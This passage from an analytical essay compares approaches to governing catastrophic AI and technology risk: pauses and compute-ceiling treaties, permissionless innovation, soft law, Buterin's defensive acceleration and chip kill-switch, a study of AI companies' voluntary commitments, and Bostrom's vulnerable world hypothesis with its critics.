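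These steps change the calculation in the example of five countries deciding whether to skip safety work. Each country gained 3 from skipping and suffered only 1 in expected harm, so all of them skipped. If leaders come to believe that the harm is 4, they will see no benefit in skipping, whatever the other countries do. Wood's first step raises that estimate, and his fourth lowers the value of winning. The bottlenecks and auditors are for governments that remain unconvinced. His historical example is nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. He believes it helped to change attitudes among American and Soviet leaders in the 1980s.

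Several people who replied to Wood online thought he was badly wrong. One put the chance of a pause at 1%, another called it impossible, and a third said some AI developers were ungovernable. Wood answered that powerful companies in China and the United States had complied with government controls, and that small laboratories were unlikely to have enough computing power to reach a breakthrough first.

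If a pause requires all five steps on Wood's list, and each has the same chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, his estimate of two-thirds implies about a 92% chance for each step, while the sceptic's 1% implies about 40%. The sceptic could therefore think every step quite possible and still expect the whole plan to fail. Wood's figure looks too high given that every step is difficult, though a frightening accident might bring about several of them at once. No such pause was in force by December 2026.

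### Whether a pause is likely and whether it would help

The sceptics addressed how likely a pause is, but Wood's case depends most on how much a pause would reduce the risk. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 40% if companies keep racing and 10% if the world pauses. With a two-thirds chance of a pause, the overall risk is (2/3 × 10%) + (1/3 × 40%), or 20%. With a 1% chance of a pause, it is 39.7%. Wood and his critic would disagree about the overall risk, but both would think that a pause cuts the chance of catastrophe by 30 percentage points. They would also agree that a campaign that made a pause one percentage point more likely would reduce the overall risk by 0.3 percentage points.

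Someone else might expect a pause but think it useless. Companies could keep buying chips and improving their methods during the halt, then advance rapidly when it ended. If the risk after the pause were still 40%, the likelihood of a pause would not change the overall risk. To show that a pause would help, advocates therefore need to explain how people would use the time, such as for research on controlling AI, and give some reason to expect results.

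The two questions are no longer separate if a failed attempt does harm. An agreement that restrained only the most careful companies would give the others time to catch up. If such a partial pause raised the risk to 45%, and every attempt produced either a full pause or a partial one, an attempt would be worthwhile only if 10*q* + 45(1 − *q*) were less than 40, where *q* is the probability of a full pause. This requires *q* to exceed one in seven, so an attempt would reduce the risk substantially at Wood's figure of two-thirds but increase it at 1%.

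Wood's fifth step carries this danger because it starts with few signatories. Those countries could begin with measures that are useful even if few take part, such as inspections and shared accident reports, and suspend their own development only once the leading rivals agree to do the same. Halting too early could also do lasting damage, since people who saw no benefit would be less willing to accept another halt.

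### What the proposals would halt, and until when

Another of Wood's readers, Bill Trowbridge, asked how anyone could tell better AI from AGI, and predicted that companies would keep improving AI until it became AGI. Wood directed him to *A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024. According to Wood's summary of its opening measures, written that November, *A Narrow Path* would prohibit AI systems that can break out of the environments their developers confine them to, and systems that improve other AI systems at machine speed. Developers could deploy a system only with a valid safety justification. They would need licences for training, for large amounts of computing power and for particular applications, and the licensing regime would restrict how general a system's intelligence could be.

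These limits apply directly to the capabilities people fear. But a developer may learn what a model can do only after training it, when the forbidden system already exists. ControlAI therefore also wants a science of intelligence that could predict a model's abilities before anyone switches it on. The first phase of its plan aims to hold off superintelligence for twenty years.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, prefers a limit that officials can measure in advance. Its 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI. The treaty would forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and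 require monitoring of runs above 10²². The ceiling is about a twentieth of the usual estimate for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Developers could therefore keep offering existing models that exceed the ceiling, but no one could train such models again.

A ceiling on computing is easier to enforce than a judgement about intelligence, but it becomes less effective as methods improve. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability fell by about two-thirds each year, then after four years a run of 10²² operations would achieve what had taken 10²⁴ at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the ceiling or slow the improvement in methods. The draft therefore bans some research as well as large training runs, which brings it close to what Joy proposed in 2000. Hughes's first objection then applies again, because research that reduces the computing needed for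 dangerous AI also reduces it for useful AI.

In a November 2024 essay, Wood compared four policies: urging every developer to be careful, allowing only one organisation in the world to work towards superintelligence, pausing specific steps towards it, and pausing all significant improvements in AI. He preferred pausing specific steps. He argued that careful developers would lose a race to careless ones, and that a single organisation could still lose control of what it built. Countries would be much less willing to accept a pause on all improvements, because they would doubt that they could ever get the promised benefits. Under his proposal, countries that gave up their own ambitions would receive a guaranteed share of what safer AI produced. Governments could widen the pause if the science of intelligence went badly, or let a single global body proceed if it went well.

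Wood did not say who would decide whether the science had gone well, and the conditions for ending a halt are the least developed part of all these plans. In 2024 he wanted restrictions to last until it was "absolutely clear" how to make superintelligence safe. Nobody can meet that standard for a machine that does not yet exist, so the pause would in practice be permanent, and Hughes's objections to renunciation would fully apply. Wood's 2025 wording, "highly confident", is better but still needs a numerical threshold and someone to decide whether it has been met. Scher and colleagues would keep their halt until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks, which sounds equally hard to satisfy if it means no risk at all. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 100,000 people have signed since October 2025, would lift a prohibition only after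 broad scientific agreement that the work was safe and controllable, and with strong public support. An opinion poll could test public support, but a few determined dissenters could dispute the scientific agreement indefinitely.

Whether a pause is worthwhile depends partly on its length. If each day of delay really causes 100,000 deaths, a twenty-year pause would cause 730 million, about 9% of the world's population. Someone who thinks the pause would cut the risk of extinction by 30 percentage points should accept it on those terms. Someone who expects a cut of only 5 points should reject it, but could accept a ten-year pause that achieved the same reduction.

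## The case for markets, national rules and voluntary standards

A pause and the inspections that Hughes proposed both need a body to enforce them worldwide. Many people concerned about catastrophic risks doubt that such a body could work, or expect it to do more harm than good. They would leave most decisions to companies, national governments and voluntary organisations, and some would also speed up the development of defences.

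### Freedom to innovate as the default

Permissionless innovation means people may develop and use a new technology without first asking a regulator. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, has defended it for years. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he opposed making developers prove that their systems are harmless before release, and called proposals for a global AI regulator "unwise and unlikely to work".

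Thierer thought a global regulator was unlikely to work because governments want more AI. The British government published a plan to boost growth through AI on the same day in March 2023 that the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. American federal agencies allocated $1.7 billion to AI research in the 2022 financial year, about three times as much as in 2018. He expected governments making such investments to ignore any request to limit their computing power.

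He thought it unwise because delay also does harm. People learn how to make a technology safe partly by using it, and a ban can deprive them of inventions that would have reduced other dangers. But he accepted that some precaution might be necessary for a few uses, such as autonomous weapons and automated policing with facial recognition.

Max More, a philosopher and a founder of modern transhumanism, turned this outlook into a rule in the mid-2000s. His proactionary principle puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a technology. They have to count the restriction's direct costs and the benefits everyone would forgo, and judge technological risks by the same standard as natural ones. Much of this is compatible with Wood's proportionate precaution, under which the losses from inaction also count. But More would consider a restriction only if the possible harm were severe and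 reasonably probable. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800,000 lives, yet it could fail More's test for being too improbable.

Under Thierer's approach, developers do the most to reduce catastrophic risk, because they often notice new dangers first and want the public to accept their products. Professional bodies write safety standards, governments apply existing laws, and rival states keep talking, as Washington and Moscow did over their Cold War hotline. This approach protects much better against dangers that appear gradually or in small accidents than against a first accident too large to learn from.

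Thierer replies in part by citing the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who warned in 1951 that human life could end before the end of the century unless a single government controlled all the major weapons. No such government appeared, and people survived. Their survival is weak evidence that the danger was small. If the risk of a war that ended human life had been 1% a year, people would still have had a 61% chance of avoiding one for fifty years.

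When a country refuses to follow shared norms, Thierer relies on other countries to respond with export controls and sanctions. He also expects some governments to use sabotage. His example is Stuxnet, a computer virus, probably made by the United States and Israel, that disabled equipment for enriching uranium in Iran. It also infected computers elsewhere, and Thierer is unsure how much it delayed the Iranian programme. He calls the prospect of such sabotage uncomfortable and warns that it could lead to war.

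His warning counts against his own position. Without a global regulator, powerful states can still coerce others, but they choose the targets themselves and nobody independent checks their evidence. Hughes's plan could also lead to military force, but only after inspectors reported and, presumably, the Security Council voted.

### Soft law and someone to coordinate it

AI develops faster than legislatures act, a mismatch that Wallach and Marchant (2018) called a "pacing gap". In *Toward the agile and comprehensive international governance of AI and robotics* (2019), they predicted that regulators would lack suitable rules by the time new applications began to affect society. Soft law can help fill the gap because a company, professional body or charity can issue a code without waiting for a legislature.

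This freedom also produces too many codes. Nanotechnology had more than a dozen major voluntary programmes, run by separate groups that rarely coordinated. In *Coordinating Technology Governance* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2015), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, proposed a governance coordinating committee for each major technology, which they compared to an orchestra conductor. The committee would track existing rules and codes, look for gaps and contradictions, and bring companies, officials and critics together to deal with them.

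A committee for DNA synthesis, for example, would list the suppliers and agencies that already had screening rules. It might find that most of these rules didn't cover benchtop machines, and ask manufacturers to agree on a common standard. If some refused, it would recommend a law. Marchant and Wallach wanted committees to try voluntary measures first and turn to legislation only when those were impossible or inadequate. They also thought a committee could use the prospect of clumsier legislation to persuade an industry to regulate itself.

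The committee could not compel anyone. Marchant and Wallach acknowledged that soft law is generally unenforceable, does not guarantee that the whole industry will take part, and gives the public fewer procedural rights than ordinary regulation. Thierer suggested that large companies can enforce a standard indirectly by refusing to buy from suppliers that ignore it. But this has no effect on a military laboratory, or on a company whose customers do not care whether it follows the standard.

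The precedents are also discouraging. Marchant and Wallach's closest example was the International Council on Nanotechnology, which brought companies and outside groups together to discuss health and environmental risks. It depended mainly on industry members who paid $50,000 a year, which made some campaign groups reluctant to join. It was inactive by 2015. Two comparable projects, on food biotechnology and nanotechnology, each lasted about six years. A committee watching for rare catastrophes might operate for decades before giving its most important warning, so it would need much more secure funding.

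Wallach was a fellow of IEET, according to IEET's *Wallach Publishes in Prestigious NAS Journal* (2015), and technoprogressives have little reason to oppose his committees. One of these committees could be the small, trusted office that begins Wood's spiral of trust. Technoprogressives and Thierer disagree about whether it should later gain legal powers.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon et al., 2020) lists such committees among the decentralised options for AI, alongside global standards and existing international law. Thierer supports them too, and quotes the paper on the advantages of letting many bodies experiment and learn from each other. He also considers a global AI organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which he calls a quasi-nongovernmental body. But governments created the agency by treaty, and its inspectors rely on binding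 agreements. An AI organisation with similar inspection rights would be close to the regulator he rejects.

### Speeding up defences

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, shares Thierer's distrust of central authority, but he thinks it matters a great deal which technologies come first. He made this case in a long essay in late 2023, which Fortune (2023) presented as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) developed it further. Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, means speeding up technologies that make defence easier relative to attack and do not give more power to a central authority. Scientists, open-source programmers, investors and charitable funders would do most of this work. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Buterin, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme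 inspired by his essay.

He illustrates the idea with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring and other early-warning systems have stopped two earlier outbreaks. This time people have pocket devices that detect the virus, filtered indoor air, and open instructions for making a vaccine. Only about 60% follow simple advice to wear a mask when the virus is present and stay at home when infected, but the outbreak still fades within two months.

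Air filters and voluntary advice could together stop an outbreak, though the margin might be narrow. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filters reduce this to 1.5. If the 60% who follow the advice each infect half as many people as they otherwise would, the average falls to 1.5 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 1.05, and the outbreak still grows slowly. If they infect 60% fewer, the average is 0.96 and the outbreak shrinks. Widespread filters help even when people ignore the advice, so improving them reduces the need for compliance.

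Defensive acceleration works better than a ban when some parties refuse to cooperate. Buterin argues that under a general slowdown, whoever cheats most successfully gets ahead. He accepts that restraint can work for a time, as it has with nuclear weapons, but not forever. A vaccine or a secure operating system, by contrast, protects people even if a rival government has signed no agreement.

The weakness is that an attacker needs only one route that the defenders have missed. Wood objects to relying on faster development of good technologies because many protective tools are dual-use. For example, software that finds security flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them.

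Buterin was most convinced by another objection, that building all these defences could take decades while superintelligent AI might arrive within a few years, so someone would also have to slow down the dangerous work. He responded in 2025 with two measures. He would first use legal liability, making people pay for harm caused by AI. He considered holding users, businesses that offer AI services and developers liable. He also suggested including the owners of hijacked equipment, which would encourage them to secure it.

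Liability can encourage companies to adopt good security without inspectors visiting every office, but it is weak against the largest disasters. If a company worth $100 billion causes $5 trillion of damage, its owners can lose at most 2% of that amount, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Buterin also acknowledges that liability would not restrain armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

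If liability proved insufficient, his second measure would let major international bodies cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% in an emergency, for a year or two, while people prepared for more capable AI. Manufacturers would fit industrial AI hardware with a secure chip that let it run only if it received three signatures from these bodies every week, at least one of them from a body without military ties. The signatures would apply to every device at once, so nobody could exempt a favoured country or army.

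This would give three international bodies great power over the world's AI, even though the plan is meant to avoid central control. Any one of them could stop the machines by withholding its signature. If each had an independent 1% chance per year of doing so because of an error, blackmail or a cyberattack, the chance of an unnecessary shutdown would be about 3% a year. Buterin's safeguard against favouritism also works only if all industrial chips have the lock. A country with its own chip factories could refuse to include it, and someone would then have to inspect the factories. Buterin regards the brake as temporary, because he expects that within about five years a laptop will be able to do what now requires a supercomputer.

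### Testing the technoprogressive replies

Hughes points out that much twentieth-century innovation came from regulated laboratories, many of them publicly funded. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks innovation needs a government that stays out of the way. The internet, Thierer's favourite precedent, supports Hughes's point. Thierer praises its engineers for governing by "running code and rough consensus", but their network grew out of a project funded by the American defence department.

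The internet also supports Thierer's argument, because its inventors did not need a licence for each new use. A government can fund a technology without requiring prior approval for its uses. Thierer cites the view that regulation slowed learning in nuclear power, nanotechnology and aviation. Hughes's examples do not rule this out, and a global licensing system could most delay useful work by people who could not afford to comply.

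A stronger reply is that markets spend too little on protection against rare disasters. Suppose a drug would cost $1 billion to develop and has a 1% chance of being needed in the next decade, when it would prevent $1 trillion of damage. Its expected value to society is $10 billion. If the company could charge $50 billion during the emergency, its expected revenue would still be only $500 million, so it would not develop the drug even under permissionless innovation.

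Buterin agrees with much of this. He calls public-goods funding "essential" to his programme, because open designs that anyone can copy are hard to sell at a profit. He has worked on quadratic funding, which uses a shared pool of money to top up small donations. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the project receives $10,000, but if one person gives $100, it receives only $100. Projects with broad support therefore get more money, and officials don't have to choose which ones to fund.

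Quadratic funding may still underfund protection against unlikely disasters. Buterin reports that it tends to become a popularity contest, and that essential work out of public view gets little money. People also judge scale badly. In a study he cites, participants offered about $80 to save birds whether 2,000 or 200,000 were at risk. His newer proposal asks jurors to compare two projects at a time and uses AI models to extend their judgements to thousands more. This might produce better choices, but someone still has to provide the money.

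Governments are not reliable funders either, as the failure of the disease-surveillance bill in Congress showed. The argument about markets therefore makes a clearer case for public funding than for a global regulator. To justify the regulator, a technoprogressive has to add that some dangers remain even when defences have enough money.

The third reply is that voluntary rules do not bind the reckless, which is almost true by definition because a reckless company can decline to sign. But binding rules can fail too, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. The practical questions are how many actors a voluntary rule reaches, what they do after signing, and whether a law would reach the rest.

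### Whether AI companies kept their promises

The best evidence on voluntary standards comes from eight commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Their promises included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, supporters said the commitments were faster and more flexible than legislation and let officials try out possible policies.

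*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on them, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

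Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and zeros for eleven of the 16. This is a serious gap for catastrophic risk because nobody can recall a stolen model. Anthropic was the only company that publicly described a programme for detecting insider threats, and only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing non-public information with the government. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps them promote their products.

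The scores measure disclosure rather than conduct. A company could protect its models well and keep the details secret, and except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof that they kept their commitments. Some commitments also suited companies that built their own models better than companies that mostly used other people's. But Wang and colleagues sometimes gave credit for a helpful step even when the company also did something that undermined it. The average of 92% for labelling AI-made images and audio is partly misleading, because companies that made neither often passed automatically.

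The study also has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether a company tested its models because it had promised to or would have done so anyway. Nor does it cover companies that never signed. The results therefore support a narrower version of the technoprogressive reply. Even among companies willing to make public promises to the White House, outsiders could confirm only about half of the commitments. But the leading developers did much better than the rest, so voluntary rules may have some influence on visible companies with reputations to protect.

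Wang and colleagues recommended more precise promises, tailored to each kind of company and backed by evidence that the public can check. One easy way to provide it would be a transparency report six months after signing. These changes would make broken promises easier to see but would not create a penalty for them. The scores are nearly two years old, so they are weak evidence of how the companies behave now. Voluntary screening has a longer record in DNA synthesis, where it still left gaps in coverage after two decades.

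### The four approaches compared

The entries below are judgements about how each approach would probably work, assuming that its supporters put it into practice reasonably well.

| | Permissionless innovation | Soft law and coordinating committees | Defensive acceleration | Technoprogressive regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | New products arrive quickly; most restrictions follow evidence of harm | Codes can appear within months | Some defences are ready now; others need years of research | A treaty could take a decade; an existing agency could act quickly |
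| Coverage | National laws stop at the border | Mostly willing participants | Anyone who can obtain the defence, whatever their government has signed | Member states and the companies they control; small secret laboratories may escape |
| Enforcement | Courts at home; export controls, sanctions or sabotage abroad | Customers, reputation and the threat of legislation | Defences need little; liability needs courts, and the chip lock needs inspectors | Inspections, loss of licences, sanctions and possibly force |
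| Cost of error | Small for correctable harms, unlimited if the first accident is catastrophic | A bad code is easy to revise but can give false reassurance | Wasted money, or a tool that helps attackers | A wrongful halt delays benefits widely; a missed danger affects every member |
| Risk of abuse | Powerful companies and states face few checks | Companies may steer a committee they pay for | Low for open tools, high for control of the chip signatures | High if a government or company captures the agency |

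No approach does best on every row, and the right choice depends heavily on whether people could recover from the first serious mistake. A flawed translation program can go on sale without a licence because users will notice its errors and competitors will fix them. An engineered virus could spread before anyone notices it, so it requires defences already in place and controls on the people able to make it. Superintelligent AI is the hardest case, since nobody has shown that defences would work against it, and even Buterin would want a way to switch off most of the world's AI hardware.

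The approaches can also support one another. Better air filters would give inspectors more time to trace an outbreak, and a voluntary code can become the first draft of a law. But Marchant and Wallach's committees bargain with companies partly by pointing to the legislation that might follow if talks fail. If a government accepted Thierer's advice and ruled out licensing in advance, the committees would have much less leverage.

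## The danger of a global authority with too much power

Hughes wanted a stronger global regulator than Thierer or Buterin would accept, but Nick Bostrom, who founded IEET with him, has considered powers that go much further. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what it would take to survive any technology people might invent, including one that let almost anyone destroy a city. His heavily qualified answer involved governments able to watch everyone all the time and a global body able to overrule any state. An authority with those powers might never give them up, which would be an example of the lock-in that Wood warns against.

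### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He thinks people have avoided drawing a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

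Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that a nuclear bomb needed only glass, metal and a battery, rather than plutonium or enriched uranium. Szilard could hardly persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. Governments could confiscate glass, but pieces would remain everywhere, and enough people would make bombs with them to destroy many cities.

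According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines this condition by three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible, even crimes that more than 99% of the population strongly condemns.
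- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. In a world of eight billion people, 15% is 1.2 billion deaths, so his vulnerable world hypothesis covers disasters well short of extinction. He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

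| Type | How civilisation is devastated | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People use a technology in good faith, unaware of a hidden danger | A physics experiment that converts the planet into "strange matter" | More careful study, and a way to stop others rushing ahead |
| 1 | A technology is so destructive and easy to use that a few malicious people are enough | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing in every country |
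| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, gain a reason to use their destructive power | Nuclear weapons that make it safe to strike first | Global governance |
| 2b | A great many people gain a reason to do slight damage, which adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, plus policing if the damage is hard to see |

Physicists have made the kind of mistake that the first type requires. They predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom considers it lucky that they made their mistake in that calculation and not in the earlier one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

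Bostrom considers two gentler remedies and finds them insufficient. He argues that giving up all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, though avoiding particular lines of research can make sense. Changing people's motives would help with a handful of rival states but hardly at all with a Type 1 technology. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would cut that risk by only 5–10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take. If the number needed could be anything from one to a million, with each of the six factors of ten equally likely, halving the number of willing people would cut the risk by about 5%, because a halving spans only about 0.3 of one factor of ten.

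The remaining options are preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, governments could monitor everyone for less than 1% of world output. Every country would have to take part if a single engineered virus could kill billions. He compares a state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

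Bostrom also explains why governments might not be able to wait until the danger is clear. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A surveillance system would take years to build, whereas a blogger could explain how to misuse a newly published discovery within days. Governments might therefore build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" carries a risk even if nobody intends to activate it.

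### What Bostrom recommends

Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. He says little about the difficulties of policing and global governance and almost nothing about their drawbacks, and he warns readers not to infer that the drawbacks are minor. He claims only a "pro tanto" reason for strengthening both, one that other considerations may outweigh. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and he does not judge whether strengthening them would be good overall.

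Bostrom's argument also supports only particular powers. Governments would need to suppress acts that a very large majority condemns, and a global body would need to settle only those disputes where failure would devastate civilisation. However, the argument does not require that body to be legitimate. Bostrom writes that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, one dominant superpower could impose a solution on everyone else.

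He suggests starting with partial measures, such as tracking dangerous materials, vetting laboratory staff and protecting whistleblowers. However, he states in the summary of policy implications that a general ability to deal with easy mass destruction would require "a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Someone who read only the summary could easily mistake this for a recommendation.

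Part of his conclusion also follows from his definitions. He defines a Type 1 technology as one that devastates civilisation under present conditions, so by definition ordinary defences have failed. If people could make a vaccine faster than a virus spread, that virus would not qualify. The practical question is whether any such technology exists. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes an opposite view, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which people are extremely unlikely ever to find something that makes their destruction nearly inevitable. He sees a range of positions between the two. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

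Hughes proposes much less surveillance than Bostrom's panopticon. His inspectors would watch laboratories, materials and machines, whereas Bostrom's officers would watch people. Under the scheme Hughes adopted, an international register would show where a DNA synthesiser was. In Bostrom's panopticon, a tag around the owner's neck would also show everything the owner typed, said and read. The two proposals are closest on partial measures, although Bostrom goes further on DNA. He suggests that a few closely monitored companies make it for everyone, so that nobody else needs a machine.

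Bostrom's argument exposes a gap in Hughes's plan. If a small laboratory that inspectors had missed could kill billions, inspecting the known ones would not be enough. But the panopticon would damage the safeguard Hughes trusts most, people's freedom to expose dangerous work, because few technicians would talk to a reporter while wearing a government microphone.

### Whether one authority would make people safer

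In *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (2018), the American law professor Craig Lerner argued that a global authority would spread its mistakes everywhere. Experts often misjudge threats. Hardly anyone predicted the collapse of the Soviet Union, and almost no analyst imagined the attacks of September 2001. Within a single institution, people who disagree with their superiors tend to lose influence and have often left by the time events prove them right.

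Lerner prefers separate groups that compete. If ten teams each have a 10% chance of solving a problem, there is a 65% chance that at least one will succeed, provided the teams are independent. The space shuttle *Challenger* had more than one seal on its booster rockets, but cold weather affected all the seals in the same way.

Lerner's reasoning works well when one success protects everybody, as with a vaccine or the deflection of an asteroid, but it fails when one mistake harms everybody. If 195 countries each had a 99% chance of preventing the release of an engineered virus in a given year, the chance that all of them would succeed is only about 14%. In Lerner's main examples, one success is enough. He credits NASA, which answers to the US Congress, with finding most of the dangerous asteroids, and he praises the Manhattan Project as a national effort with clear lines of responsibility.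 The Manhattan Project is an awkward example because it created a weapon that governments have struggled to control ever since.

Lerner also doubts that countries would agree to a global authority, because those that lead in AI or nanotechnology would give up the most. He adds that individuals and small groups can do some of this research cheaply, so a regulator would need intrusive powers to find them. Bostrom would agree that it would need these powers, but Lerner considers this a reason not to create the regulator.

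Lerner warns that officials who believe they are saving humanity may become overconfident and trample on the liberty of anyone who objects. He does not want to exaggerate the danger of tyranny, but thinks it belongs on the list of possible global catastrophes. He concludes that nation-states threaten liberty less than a global sovereign would. The totalitarian governments of the twentieth century were all nation-states, so people could escape to other countries, and other countries could outcompete or defeat those governments. Under a tyranny that covered the whole world, there would be no other country to escape to or to oppose it.

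Governments may also overreact to a threat and make things worse. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, call this the "Stomp Reflex". They note that the United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 2001 attacks, and that it became the broad basis for mass surveillance. They found little or no evidence that this surveillance had prevented terrorist attacks. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the size and severity of the disaster. The study suggests that emergency powers may increase deaths, but governments may also use more powers in disasters that are worse in ways the study could not measure.

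The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, worries that surveillance would create more of the people it is meant to stop. He named the effect after Ye Wenjie, a young scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of those who would destroy civilisation. If so, stricter surveillance would produce more radicals, and governments would respond with still more surveillance. He therefore wants governments to limit totalitarian movements and help people leave them.

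The vicious circle is a more convincing argument about freedom than about catastrophe. His main evidence is a novel, and another of its villains turns to violence because of radical environmentalism. Most known biological attackers lived in democracies, though a cult such as Aum Shinrikyo might count as totalitarian under his broad definition, which includes ideologies as well as governments. Bostrom's estimate also implies that the effect would have to be large to matter. If halving the number of would-be destroyers cuts the risk by only 5–10%, doubling the number should not raise the risk by much more than that.

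Ćirković's other suggestion, also meant as an addition to Bostrom's framework, is to map possible technologies before anyone invents them. The map would show how each technology depends on others, like the technology trees in strategy games. Researchers could build it from patent records, expert surveys and computer models, and governments could then steer research away from dangerous branches. This would suit technoprogressives because governments could restrict a few projects instead of watching everyone.

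It would also tell attackers where to look, so whoever wrote it would face Szilard's dilemma. And they might not recognise the worst dangers in time. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium sand, whose inhabitants have almost never seen fire. Once they understand enough chemistry, they realise that a little oxygen and an intense spark could set the deserts alight, so they discover the danger and learn how to cause it at the same moment.

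### Who decides what to sacrifice

A global authority for preventing existential risk would need to define it. Cremer and Kemp object that a small group has supplied the most influential definition. In Bostrom's early papers, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it permanently fails to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible control over nature. A billion years of fair, sustainable life without major new technology would then be an existential catastrophe, like extinction. Cremer and Kemp suspect that few people would agree. An authority with this definition in its charter could treat a peaceful movement against new technology as a threat to humanity.

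This criticism applies to technoprogressives too, because their movement grew out of transhumanism. Cremer and Kemp cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Such a group might be correct about the future, but it has no right to decide for everyone else. Cremer and Kemp want to separate the study of what could kill everyone from the debate over which futures are worth having, and put proposals for reducing risk to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

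They are less fair when they call surveillance and preventive policing Bostrom's "preferred solution", because he makes no overall recommendation. They reply that he published the idea in a policy journal, with policy implications, and promoted it in a talk with more than 2.5 million views. He could certainly have foreseen that some governments would find the idea useful.

Cremer and Kemp may also expect too much of democracy when they suggest that citizens are unlikely to accept extreme sacrifices for speculative benefits. An elected Congress passed the Patriot Act, and Bostrom expects that the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after terrorists had destroyed several cities. Citizens' assemblies would therefore need to set limits before an emergency, and judges would need the power to enforce them during one.

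Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates the effects of automated systems. They take long-term risks seriously but reject AGI as the sole focus of policy. They mainly criticise calculations that multiply a small, uncertain probability of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people. The result exceeds any harm to people alive now, so violations of their rights can always seem unimportant.

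They suggest a different route to disaster, in which rights violations weaken democracy, countries lose the ability to cooperate, and nobody can then deal with an existential threat. They acknowledge that researchers would need to test whether forecasters neglect such routes. Their programme includes assessing how AI systems affect fundamental rights, checking election misinformation, and investigating discrimination and the working conditions of people who train AI.

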